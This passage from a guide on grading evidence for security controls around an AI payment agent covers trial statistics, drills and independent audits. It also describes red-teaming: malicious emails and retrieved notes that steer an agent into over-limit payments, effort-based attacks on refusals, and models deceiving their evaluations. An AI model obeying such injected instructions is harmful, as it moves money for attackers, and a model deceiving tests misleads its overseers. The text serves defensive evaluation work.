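She should also send ordinary payments with the limit on, because a server that rejects everything would pass a test that contained only fraud. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organisation GovAI recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends a separate report for each major deployment configuration, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards.

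Then the tester has to decide what counts as a failure. The agent's reply is easy to collect but may be misleading. As Srivastava points out, an agent can give a customer a correct answer after making an unauthorized tool call. For C1, the tester should count payment instructions that reach the bank's side of the connection, whatever the agent writes about them. If the relevant events are scattered through a long record, someone has to read it. The AI Security Institute's open-source tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

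### What a clean run shows

If a control fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the chance of no failures in 29 trials is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in 29 trials can therefore conclude, with about 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 per cent.

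To get an upper bound for any number of clean trials, she sets this chance equal to 1 − c, where c is the confidence level, and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a control's failure rate is below 10 per cent takes 29 trials with no failures. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299, and below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. After n trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

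If many teams ran tests of a fixed size and calculated their bounds this way, at least 95 per cent of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. This is easy to misread as a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below one particular bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a preprint on detecting AI-written text that derives the same formula, notes that the bound is neither a probability for the failure rate nor a prediction of zero errors. An assessor who wants a probability needs a starting estimate, such as the 50 per cent used earlier to compare ten trials with a policy.

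People also confuse the confidence level with the threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies these bounds to systems trained by trial and error, separates the two. The confidence level accounts for the uncertainty from a limited number of trials, while the threshold is how much risk the company will tolerate. A company that wants more confidence from the same test has to accept a higher bound. For example, sixty trials without a failure give a bound of 4.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence and 7.4 per cent at 99 per cent.

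If some trials fail, the tester finds the failure rate at which she would see that many failures or fewer only 5 per cent of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and the formula above is its special case for zero failures. One failure in 60 trials gives a bound of 7.7 per cent. The more familiar method, adding a margin of error based on the normal distribution, is unreliable here. With no failures, it gives a margin of zero, which would mean the control never fails. According to *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008), the normal approximation can fall well short of its stated confidence for rare events, even with very large samples.

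### One-sided and two-sided bounds

There are two common ways to calculate a 95 per cent bound. A one-sided bound allows a 5 per cent risk that the true failure rate is above it. A two-sided interval splits that risk into 2.5 per cent on each side, so its upper end is higher.

| Clean trials | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 11.9% |
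| 30 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.2% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.12% |

Srivastava uses one-sided bounds to calculate how many trials a team needs, but two-sided intervals in the refund example. A team that planned 29 trials using the one-sided bound and judged them by the two-sided interval would miss its 10 per cent threshold even if every trial was clean, because the two-sided interval requires 36 clean trials.

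A one-sided bound makes sense for a security control because the company only needs to know how high the control's failure rate could be. But the team must choose the method before the test and name it in the report. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, NIST also asks evaluators in a draft guide to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to extend a result beyond its intended scope.

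### Planning the number of trials

For a threshold of 5 per cent with a one-sided bound, a test needs at least 59 trials, and at that size a single failure leaves the claim unsupported. If the control's true failure rate is 1 per cent, a fifth of the threshold, the chance of no failures is only about 55 per cent. The team would therefore fail to support a true claim almost half the time.

A larger test can allow one failure. With at most one failure in 93 trials, the bound is still below 5 per cent, and a control with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass about 76 per cent of the time. The team has to choose between these designs in advance. If it plans 60 trials, sees a failure and then adds 33 more, it gets a second chance to pass that the calculation doesn't account for. Using results to decide when to stop requires a different statistical procedure, as *Two Conformal Constructions*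 points out.

Discarding failed runs makes an unreliable control more likely to appear to pass. A control that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 4.6 per cent chance of passing 60 trials in a row. If the team blames each failure on a faulty test setup and starts again, for up to ten runs, the chance of getting a run without failures rises to about 38 per cent. The record should therefore include every run and the reason for any restart. Repairing the control does justify a new count, because the earlier failures came from the old version.

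### The results for C1 and C4

A team independent of the people who build and run the payment agent tested C1. The team forced 60 varied attempts to get a payment past the limit, and none succeeded. The company had set a threshold of 5 per cent for the success rate and chosen a one-sided upper bound. That bound is 4.9 per cent, which meets the threshold, so C1 has E4 evidence. With a two-sided interval, the upper end would have been 6.0 per cent and the claim would have stayed unresolved.

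If one payment had gone through, the bound would have missed the threshold. More seriously, there would have been a way around the limit, and an attacker who found it could have used it repeatedly because a server follows fixed rules. The engineers would have needed to find and close the gap, and the team would then have needed to retest the server.

The 5 per cent threshold is also lenient for a critical control when an attacker can keep trying. Srivastava calculates that even with a failure rate of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts. A lower threshold would need far more trials, but for a simple server rule, an engineer at the company can instead read the code that enforces the limit and check that every payment has to pass through it. This covers cases that the test left out, and the test is still useful because it can reveal mistakes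 in her reading.

The people who operate C4, the data access rules, tested it themselves. They drew 30 records at random from those that the agent has no right to read, and tried to open each one with the agent's credentials. None opened, so they found no exceptions. The one-sided bound is 9.5 per cent, just under the threshold of 10 per cent. This is E3 evidence, more than the E2 that a non-critical control requires.

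The bound for C4 applies to the restricted records as a whole and is weak evidence about any small group of them. If a mistake in the rules exposed one folder holding 1 per cent of the records, 30 random draws would miss that folder about 74 per cent of the time. If the folder held the suppliers' bank details, the operators should test it separately.

### The refund agent

Srivastava's refund agent is an example of how such results lead to a decision. The counts are invented, the intervals are two-sided, and both rate thresholds are 10 per cent.

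| Claim | Test result | Upper end of interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved note can't override the refund policy | 3 of 20 notes led to an over-limit request | Not needed | Refuted |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds (first test) | 0 of 25 forced attempts succeeded | 13.7% | Unresolved |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds (retest) | 0 of 60 forced attempts succeeded | 6.0% | Supported |
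| Account data reaches only the customer it belongs to | 0 of 60 forced attempts succeeded | 6.0% | Supported |
| No unauthorised refund is completed | No results from production-like use | None | Unresolved |

The first claim is categorical and needs no interval. Twenty-five attempts would not have resolved the claim about the server, even with a one-sided bound. At this stage, Srivastava confines the agent to a sandbox, a test environment with no access to real money.

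After the company adds the server-side check, reviewers from outside the build team repeat the test. Their result now supports the claim about the server, but only for this version of the system and the 10 per cent threshold. It would not support a threshold of 1 per cent.

Full deployment remains blocked because the last claim, a prohibition, is still unresolved, and Srivastava's rules don't allow deployment while a prohibition lacks support. Sixty forced attempts in a sandbox provide no evidence about refunds in production-like use, where staff may override the check or a second payment route may exist. The first claim is also a problem because the rules forbid deployment when a claim that matters to the decision has been refuted. Srivastava marks it "contained later" and doesn't list it among the reasons for the block, so its effect on the decision is unclear.

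The agent instead gets a limited pilot with 5 per cent of customer tickets for 30 days. The small share limits how many customers a failure could affect, but those inside the pilot still depend on the server's checks for protection. Srivastava allows the pilot only because there is evidence that those checks work. The pilot could also supply some of the missing results, but the example does not specify how many clean refunds would settle the last claim. No finite number could prove that an unauthorised refund will never happen, so somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

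### Comparing results with and without a control

A good result with the control on doesn't show how much the control contributed. Suppose the company tests C3, the email filter, with 80 malicious emails and the agent obeys one. The filter may have stopped the other 79, or the model might have ignored them without it. The company can find out by sending similar emails with the filter off.

In an invented example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures (30 per cent) led to harm without the control, and 1 of 80 (1.25 per cent) did with it. From these rates alone, the control would prevent 96 per cent of the harm. Because both rates come from small samples, Srivastava divides the highest plausible rate with the control, about 6.8 per cent, by the lowest plausible rate without it, about 16.6 per cent. The ratio is 0.41, so the cautious conclusion is that the control prevents at least 59 per cent of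 the harm. Each of the two limits has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the conclusion holds with at least 95 per cent confidence.

For this comparison to be valid, the control must be the only difference between the two runs. If the company also changed the agent's prompt between runs, it couldn't tell which change had helped. The safest design is to assign emails at random to the run with the control or the run without it, and to do both runs at the same time on the same version of the agent.

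A control can be hard to switch off completely. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by Meta in which models supposedly "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Leftover safeguards lower the failure rate in the "off" condition, which can make both the danger and the control's benefit look smaller. The paper also found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards, although OpenAI did so for its o1 model. The models it reviewed are now old, and reporting may have changed since.

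They argue that either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous if someone gets around its refusals, while one that answers such requests may be harmless because it lacks the knowledge to help. Similarly, if the payment agent's current model ignores malicious emails even with C3 off, the company can't credit C3 with stopping them, and a new model might obey them. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends testing both the underlying model and the full system.

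Some controls should never be turned off in the live system. The company can instead run the "off" condition on a copy that has no connection to the bank, provided the copy matches the live configuration in every other way that matters.

### When trials are not independent

All of these bounds assume that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions named in the claim. Both assumptions need checking. If a tester writes six malicious emails and makes ten small variations of each, she has 60 emails but perhaps only six different ideas. A filter that recognises one variation will probably recognise the other nine. In the worst case, she effectively has only six trials, and six clean trials give an upper bound of 39 per cent.

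*Two Conformal Constructions* gives a similar warning about test documents that share an author or come from related prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that separates the sources of variation in benchmark results and estimates each item's difficulty. For a small test, it may be enough to record which trials share an origin and calculate the bound a second time using the number of groups instead of the number of trials. The result is fragile if the claim passes only when each email is counted separately.

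Representative conditions are also hard to arrange. Trials without failures on a quiet day are weak evidence of how a control will perform on the last day of the month, when the payment server handles ten times as many requests. Srivastava recommends testing important controls under heavy load, during partial outages and when monitoring has failed. For the payment server, a tester could cut its connection to the database that stores the day's total. The server should then refuse payments, because it can no longer check whether they would exceed the limit.

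### When the attacker adapts

A failure rate measured on random attempts can understate an attacker's success rate, because he looks for an attempt that works and then repeats it. Suppose 1 per cent of the possible malicious emails get past C3. A tester who draws 60 at random has about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. An attacker who finds one can send it a hundred times, and his success rate may then be close to 100 per cent, even if the tester's failure rate was accurate for random emails.

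Fixed test sets have made defences look stronger than they were, and adaptive testers later defeated those defences. NIST found this when it compared older and newer tests of the same model. It regards competitions, in which many people try to defeat the same defences, as an important way to keep tests up to date. A company can still use a fixed set to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, but it needs testers who can learn from their failures and try again to support a claim about how well a defence resists attackers.

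With such testers, the failure rate is less informative, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring effort instead. Each member of a red team, a group hired to defeat the safeguards, tries to get an AI assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person has got the assistant to fulfil over time. The resulting curves show how much work it takes to get around the safeguards.

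The result depends heavily on who the testers are. Clymer and colleagues argue that testers should be more competent on average than the attackers, have at least the same resources, and earn large payments for success. The developer also shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' requests, except through the normal process for fixing weaknesses, or the safeguards may learn to stop only those testers. If the testers are AI systems, the result also depends on their computing budget. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, the AI Security Institute wants readers to interpret estimates of AI cyber risk in light of the budget behind them.

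Some safeguards are easier to test separately. If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts, the red team would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell the red team when a ban would have happened, and add a time penalty. A second team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account.

For C3, the company could write a claim about effort, such as that no tester who knows how the filter works can get a malicious instruction through to the payment server within 80 hours. The company has to set the number of testers, their knowledge and the time limit before testing, and base them on what an attacker could gain. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), a post about the same paper, the AI Security Institute argues that thresholds on measured effectiveness make it possible to base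 deployment decisions openly on the results. Clymer and colleagues admit that they turn effort into risk with a toy model whose inputs are very uncertain. The effort measurements are useful without that model, but they apply only to the tested version and level of effort.

### Alerts

An alert from C6 does not stop a payment by itself. Someone has to see the alert, understand it and stop the payment before the money leaves, so a test that ends when the alert appears on a screen leaves out most of the control.

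The company can test this whole process with a drill. It sends a suspicious but harmless payment through the system without warning the staff on duty, and measures how long somebody takes to block it. Some drills should happen at night or at the weekend, when an attacker might prefer to act. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that developers practise their response to new weaknesses before deploying a system.

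The average delay can be misleading. Suppose staff take five minutes to block the payment in nine drills and three hours in the tenth. The average is 22.5 minutes, which is not close to the delay in any of the drills. If the bank releases payments after 20 minutes, the useful result is that nine drills succeeded and one failed.

Srivastava multiplies three probabilities: that the system detects the failure, that somebody then intervenes in time, and that the intervention contains the harm. In an invented example, the highest values are 90, 80 and 80 per cent. Their product is about 58 per cent, so even at these values more than four failures in ten would go uncontained. The separate figures show which part of the control to improve. A better detector would help little if most alerts arrive while nobody is watching.

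Success rates need a lower bound, because the danger is that the true rate is lower than the observed one. In the refund example, staff intervened in time in all ten drills. The lower end of the two-sided interval is 69 per cent, so the drills can't rule out a 30 per cent failure rate. Ten drills are still worth running, because they can reveal a fault such as a wrong telephone number on the first day, which a company can fix without any statistics.

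### Human approval

To test C2, somebody has to plant fraudulent payments in the approvers' queue and count how many they approve. To show that C2 meets the 5 per cent limit in its claim, the company needs at least 59 planted payments if the approvers miss none, or 93 if they miss one.

The planted payments have to arrive at a normal rate. If half the queue is fraudulent, the approvers will notice and check everything. At one planted payment per working day, 59 of them would take almost three months, and the company might change the approval screen in the meantime. Planting them faster would make the test less realistic. A sensible compromise is to spread them over several weeks, vary the days, and record the workload each time.

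The approvers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which payments are planted. If an approver misses a planted payment, the money mustn't reach a fraudster's account, so the test team can have the payment server hold it after approval or send it to an account that the company controls. The type of fraud should also vary, because an approver who always spots a changed account number may overlook an invoice for goods that never arrived.

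The company should break down the results by approver. If three people share the work and one of them misses most of the planted payments, the overall rate hides a problem that the company could fix with training. In that case the trials also aren't independent, because the outcome depends heavily on who is on duty.

Srivastava would count the legitimate payments that approvers refuse as well as the fraud they miss, because an approver who rejects every payment catches all the fraud but stops the business. Very short review times and almost universal approval together suggest that people are clicking without reading. Srivastava also tests for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. For C2, the agent could attach a confident but false explanation to some of the planted payments. If approvers miss more of these than of the others, the company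 should consider hiding the explanation until they have checked the invoice.

A tester should first check whether the approver has the power to block or reverse a payment. If not, Srivastava counts the oversight as refuted, however many errors the approver spots.

### Logging

A failure of C5, the logging, may go unnoticed until somebody needs the logs. Checking daily for new entries would reveal a complete breakdown, but not a missing field that an investigator needs.

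A better test is to stage an event and ask an investigator who wasn't involved to reconstruct it from the logs alone. For example, a tester could send the agent a misleading email that leads to a payment request, have an approver refuse the request, and try again with a smaller amount. She keeps a private record of what happened and when. The investigator has to work out which email started the sequence, which versions of the model and prompt were running, what the agent asked the server to do, and who refused it. The tester then compares the investigator's account with her record.

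The company should decide before the test which facts the investigator must recover and how long the work may take. A perfect reconstruction after three weeks is of little use to a payment team that has to stop a continuing fraud. The staged events should include refused and interrupted payments, because a system that logs only completed payments would not record an attacker's earlier failed attempts. The tester should also try to delete or alter a log entry with the agent's own credentials. If she can, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to do the same.

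## Finding and marking controls that are only assumed to work

Thorough tests take weeks, and few companies finish all of them before a system goes live. The company with the payment agent has tested C1 (the payment limit) and C4 (the data access rules). Its evidence for the other six controls is a policy, an interview, a diagram, some logs, ten old drills and two suppliers' reports. The owners rate all six at 3 or 4 out of 4, so someone who sees only the ratings can't tell which controls have passed a test and which are only assumed to work.

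An assumed control is one that the company counts as working when it has no evidence (E0) or only statements (E1) to support this. Such controls are easy to overlook because their files are rarely empty. The file for C8, the network isolation, contains a dated, versioned diagram, but nobody has checked it against the network.

### Kinds of weak evidence

Weak evidence usually has a recognisable flaw that limits the grade it can get. The table lists the common flaws and the highest grade each allows. These caps are part of the illustrative E0 to E4 scale, so nobody has validated them either.

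| Flaw | How it shows | Cap | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody can produce anything that bears on the claim | E0 | A look at the control or its records |
| Refused | Somebody says that evidence exists but won't show it | E0 | Access, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement |
| Stated only by an interested party | Every item leads back to whoever owns, built or sells the control | E1 | A look at the live settings or the records |
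| Inherited from a supplier | The evidence covers the supplier's service in general | E2 | A test of the service as the company uses it |
| From another configuration | The version numbers differ, or the report has none | E2 | The same test on the current configuration |
| Out of date | Something relevant has changed since the test, or the date for a retest has passed | E2 | A new test |
| Too few trials for the threshold | No trial failed, but the upper bound is above the threshold | E2 | A larger test, planned in advance |
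| Tested only by the team that built or runs the control | The testers and the owners are the same people | E3 | A test or verification by someone independent |

A cap alone does not make evidence weak. The operators' own test of C4 can't rise above E3, but C4 needs only E2.

The caps apply to pieces of evidence. If a piece has two flaws, the lower cap counts. A control gets the grade of the best piece that supports its whole claim. If different pieces support different parts of the claim, the control gets the grade of the worst-supported part. Otherwise a company could earn a high grade for C2, the human approval, by proving only the easy half of the claim.

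In each of the four flaws with a cap of E2, the assessor has real results or records, but she has to assume something before they support the claim. She may have to assume that the supplier's controls cover the service the company uses, that a difference between two configurations doesn't matter, that an update changed nothing important, or that the next fifty trials would have gone as well as the first ten. Any of these assumptions may be true, but the evidence is capped because nobody has checked them.

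Refused evidence scores E0, even though a supplier can have a good reason to withhold a report that would help an attacker. If a refusal earned any credit, suppliers with bad reports would gain by refusing. David McKeown, then a senior technology official at the Pentagon, described this incentive in Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022). He said that if his department inspected a contractor's network and found it "abysmal", the company wouldn't want that to leak. A supplier that refuses to share a report can still earn E1 by putting its claim in writing.

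Missing evidence that a system is secure is easy to mistake for evidence that it is insecure. The UK National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) counted at least 228 outdated IT systems in government departments in March 2024 and reported that the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack. Some of these systems may be well protected, so an assessor would grade the claim that they are secure as E0 and record their condition as unknown.

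The caps limit only evidence that a control works. A single connection from the agent's network to the bank that bypassed the payment server would refute the claim for C8, even if the tester had made only two attempts.

### Grading the rest of the payment agent

| Control | Best evidence | What the company still assumes | Grade | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: payment limit | Independent test, 60 attempts | The agent has no route to the bank that avoids the server | E4 | E3 |
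| C2: human approval | Policy and interview | Approvers notice fraudulent payments | E1 | E3 |
| C3: email filter | Vendor's test of another configuration | The filter works as well in the company's configuration | E2 | E2 |
| C4: data access rules | Operators' own test, 30 records | No small group of records is exposed | E3 | E2 |
| C5: logging | Assessor inspected the logs | An investigator could reconstruct a fraud from them | E2 | E2 |
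| C6: alerts | 10 of 10 drills succeeded, before a model change | Alerts and staff do as well with the new model | E2 | E2 |
| C7: provider's security | Provider's audit report | The auditor's tests cover the service the agent calls | E2 | E2 |
| C8: network isolation | Network diagram | The live network matches the diagram | E1 | E3 |

C2 and C8 fall short of the required grade, by two grades each. Both are critical, and their owners rate both at 4.

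For C2, company policy requires approvers to compare each invoice with the supplier's account number on file, and the head of accounts payable explained in an interview how they do it. She runs the control, so both are statements by an interested party. The September approval log provides no evidence about the miss rate. Testing the approvers with planted payments would raise C2 to E3 if they caught enough of them.

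The diagram for C8 shows the network that an engineer meant to build. It would look the same if a colleague had opened a port for a repair and forgotten to close it. This is probably the easiest gap in the table to close. Someone could read the live firewall rules in an afternoon, which would raise C8 to E2. They could then try to open connections from the agent's network to the bank and to the internet. If the company had set a threshold before the test and the results met it, C8 would reach E3.

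The company only assumes that C8 works, and this also affects how far it can rely on C1, which has the best evidence in the table. The independent team showed that the payment server stops oversized payments, but its 60 attempts all went through that server. If the agent can reach the bank some other way, those results don't apply to payments on that route.

The vendor's test for C3 deserves a higher grade than E1, even though the vendor wants to sell the filter. The vendor ran the filter and can hand over the results, so the assessor can look at the emails used in the test, count the failures and judge how much the configurations differ. A brochure with only a detection rate would get E1.

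The evidence for C6 has two flaws. The drills predate a change of model, and the new model may prepare payments in a different pattern, so an alert rule that suited the old model could miss suspicious payments or raise too many false alarms for staff to handle. There were also only ten drills, and even with ten successes the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, on a one-sided 95 per cent bound. If the company wants to show that staff act in time in at least 90 per cent of cases, it would need 29 drills without a failure. Repeating only the ten drills would bring the evidence up to date but leave C6 at E2.

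C7 is the hardest to improve because the company can't attack its provider's servers. SOC 2 reports usually list things the customer has to do itself, such as protecting its access keys. The company can test those, but the results would belong to a separate claim about its own conduct.

### What happened when outsiders checked

The US Department of Defense has relied for years on suppliers' statements about their own security. About 200,000 private companies supply the department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Those that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet 110 NIST security requirements. Many have assessed themselves and posted their scores, which can range from −203 to 110, in a government database.

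LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect security score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors who examined its systems in February 2024 gave it −170. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, says the two scores were less than four months apart, but the dates it gives are more than two years apart. A company's security can get worse in two years, but the government alleged that LOGZONE had lacked required controls since May 2021, before it posted the perfect score. LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) notes that the company did not admit liability, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

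Another contractor, MORSECORP, posted a positive score in 2021 that an independent assessment later contradicted. According to Thompson Hine's *Defense Contractor Settlement Underscores Need for Cybersecurity Compliance and Risk Mitigation* (2025), the company didn't update the score until June 2023 and paid a $4.6 million settlement. A vendor's article, DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), gives the claimed score as 104 and the actual score as −142.

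Prosecutors tend to pursue the worst cases, so these two can't show how large the usual error is. The department's inspector general looked at five contractors and found common shortfalls in eight areas, such as enforcing strong passwords, disabling unused accounts and scanning for malware. The best contractor fell short in four areas and two contractors fell short in seven, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023). McKeown said in 2022 that the department's assessments showed most vendors failing the standard, but Government Executive gives no figures. None of these sources compares self-scores with government scores for a random sample of contractors. They support the view that a self-score can be badly wrong and that shortfalls are common, but an assessor can't use them to decide how many points to deduct.

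Contractors seem to trust their scores less than they did. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) describes a survey in which the average self-reported score rose from 33 to 51 within a year. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of contractors with high confidence in their self-assessments fell from 89 to 65 per cent in the same period, and it had been 94 per cent in 2024. CyberSheath, a vendor in this market, commissioned the survey and may benefit if contractors worry. The two trends are compatible, because companies may have added controls while learning how closely an outside assessor would look at them.

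The Pentagon places only "low" confidence in a contractor's self-assessed security score, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. Confidence rises to "medium" if government assessors go through the contractor's security plan with its staff. Assessors can also visit the site to validate the controls.

An outside assessor who read the policy for C2 and interviewed its owner might therefore report medium confidence, but the same work would be graded E1 on the E scale. The Pentagon's levels depend on who reviews the company and how thoroughly, while the E grades depend on whether anybody has looked at the control or tried it. An assessor who has heard a good explanation of the approval process still hasn't seen an approver refuse a payment.

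### The experience in Britain

In April 2023 the British government changed how it assesses the security of government organisations. It had previously relied on what the National Audit Office, as quoted by Poland's state audit office, NIK, called "limited and subjective data". From those data, officials estimated that 25 per cent of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. Under the new scheme, GovAssure, departments still report on themselves, but independent reviewers verify the reports.

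The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that reviewers had assessed 58 critical IT systems by August 2024 and found significant gaps. Several controls that departments depend on had low maturity, including monitoring for attacks and response planning.

The estimate that three quarters of organisations missed the minimum standards was already unfavourable, so the evidence doesn't show that this is another case of flattering self-reports. The estimate also counted organisations, whereas the reviewers' findings concern individual critical systems. The improvement was mainly in detail. A department can act on a finding that its monitoring is immature, but it can't work out what to repair from a national estimate of 25 per cent.

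According to the same report, one in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. This is a reason to distrust a control like C6 when nobody has run a drill recently, because somebody has to read the alert. An assessor who checks only the alert software is assuming that someone is there to read it.

### The cost and quality of independent checks

Self-scores are unreliable, but requiring E4 for every control could be too expensive. According to GAO, the US defence department estimated in 2021 that the assessments in its new certification programme would cost from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. Small businesses make up about three quarters of the department's suppliers, and many complained. In July 2026, the department suspended the phase that would have introduced independent reviews for many contractors, saying the reviews would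 cost companies too much.

The suspension leaves the department with more self-assessments than it had planned to accept. A private company can spend its money where a failure would do the most harm, instead of testing everything or trusting everything. In the payment example, that means testing C2 and C8 before paying for an independent test of C5.

Outside auditors also make mistakes. DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) re-examined 16 audits by private firms of defence contractors' costs and found that the auditors in eight of them had not obtained enough evidence for their conclusions. The sample focused on audits in which the firms had examined large sums and questioned little, and none concerned security, so the result is not an estimate of how often security auditors fall short. It is still a reason to read the test descriptions in the report for C7, and to be suspicious of an auditor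 who examined a great deal and found nothing.

### A control that seemed obviously useful

Companies often count staff training as a security control, with a list of people who completed it as the evidence. The list is good evidence that people took the training, but the company wants to know whether they then make fewer mistakes, and most companies simply assume they do.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, checked this assumption at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. Phishing emails trick people into clicking on a harmful link or giving away a password. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent simulated phishing emails to its staff, whom it had randomly assigned to five groups. The analysis covers 19,789 of them. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page.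 In the control group, they saw an error message that didn't mention phishing.

Averaged over the ten emails in the study, the failure rate was about 12 per cent in the groups that received training and about 14 per cent in the control group, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant, so the training probably had some effect, but 56 per cent of all staff clicked on at least one link during the eight months.

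The choice of email made a much larger difference. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a fake request to reset a password, while 31 per cent clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. Suppose a hospital without a control group had sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June. Its click rate would have fallen by more than 90 per cent, and it might have reported that its training was highly effective. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier studies with positive results also lacked a true control group.

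Staff also had to take a general security course every year, and on average about 84 per cent of them were up to date. The study found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked. The estimated odds of failure were even slightly lower for people who had taken it longer ago. The course dates were not randomised, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. Still, an assessor might easily accept the 84 per cent figure as a sign of a healthy programme, although it doesn't show that the course reduces clicking.

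A likely reason the training pages had little effect is that people didn't read them. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed the interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but the study can't show whether good training works when people pay attention or careful people are just more likely to finish it.

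Training could still help the approvers in C2, who check invoices rather than links and are few enough to be taught in person. But the miss rate would stay at E1 even if every approver had a training certificate. If the company wants to credit the training, it can plant fraudulent payments before and after the course. Ideally, some approvers would take the course later and serve as a control group.

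### Assumptions that nobody has written down

In the phishing case, researchers could test the assumption because it was easy to state. Many assumptions can't be tested because the people who depend on them never write them down. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for written statements of such assumptions in the safety policies of twelve AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These policies describe how the companies intend to manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models.

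The reviewers scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company states the assumptions on which its assurance processes depend. These processes should provide positive evidence that a model is safe, especially against the risk that people lose control of it. For example, a test in which the model behaves well is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

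Ten of the twelve policies scored 10 per cent or less, which on the reviewers' scale means the text mentions the point barely or not at all. Google DeepMind's policy scored 50 per cent because it explicitly recognises that assurance depends on assumptions, such as one about a model's propensities, but doesn't set them out for particular processes. Meta's policy implicitly acknowledges that deception by a model could make evaluation results unreliable.

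The policies also had few testable thresholds. No company scored above 10 per cent for measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse. The reviewers' example of such a target is a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass a model's refusals. Without a target, an outsider can't say whether a safeguard has failed, just as nobody could refute the claim "payments are reviewed".

The review judged only published texts, so it didn't check what companies do in practice. A company may keep a careful list of assumptions without publishing it, or may break a promise in its published policy. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its policy to sharing evaluation results. They say outsiders can't tell such cases apart without independent audits.

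The review also has weaknesses. The graders revised the scores together until few disagreements remained, so the results don't show whether separate graders would agree. Their organisation, SaferAI, disclosed that it had helped write the policy of G42, one of the companies reviewed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they had scored, so its scores are now out of date. The finding about assumptions remains plausible, because ten of the twelve scores are low and most would still be low if another grader changed a few.

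Even an impressive safety policy from the payment company's model provider is only E1 evidence for C7. If the policy lists no assumptions, the company has to work out for itself what it is taking on trust.

### Finding an assumption and recording it

One way to find assumed controls is to trace each rating back to the person it came from and check whether they saw the control work. C1's rating comes from a tester who watched the server reject an oversized payment, while C8's comes from an engineer who drew a diagram. If the person only heard about the control from a colleague, it is probably assumed.

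An owner's wording can also suggest that a control is only assumed to work. "The firewall should block that" is an expectation, and "the provider handles that" often means that nobody at the company has asked the provider. If the owner says "it blocked all 40 connections we tried on 3 October", the assessor can request evidence of that test.

Starting from the harm also helps. The assessor asks the team to imagine that €50,000 has gone to a fraudster while every control was marked "in place", and to explain how it could have happened. Someone may suggest that an approver was in a hurry, that the agent reached the bank without the payment server, or that forty small payments went out overnight. Each answer reveals an assumption behind the current list of controls. The owners should answer separately before they meet, since a junior engineer may not want to contradict the head of finance about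 how carefully people read invoices.

The record of an assumption should let a stranger understand the gap and close it. For C8, the company might write:

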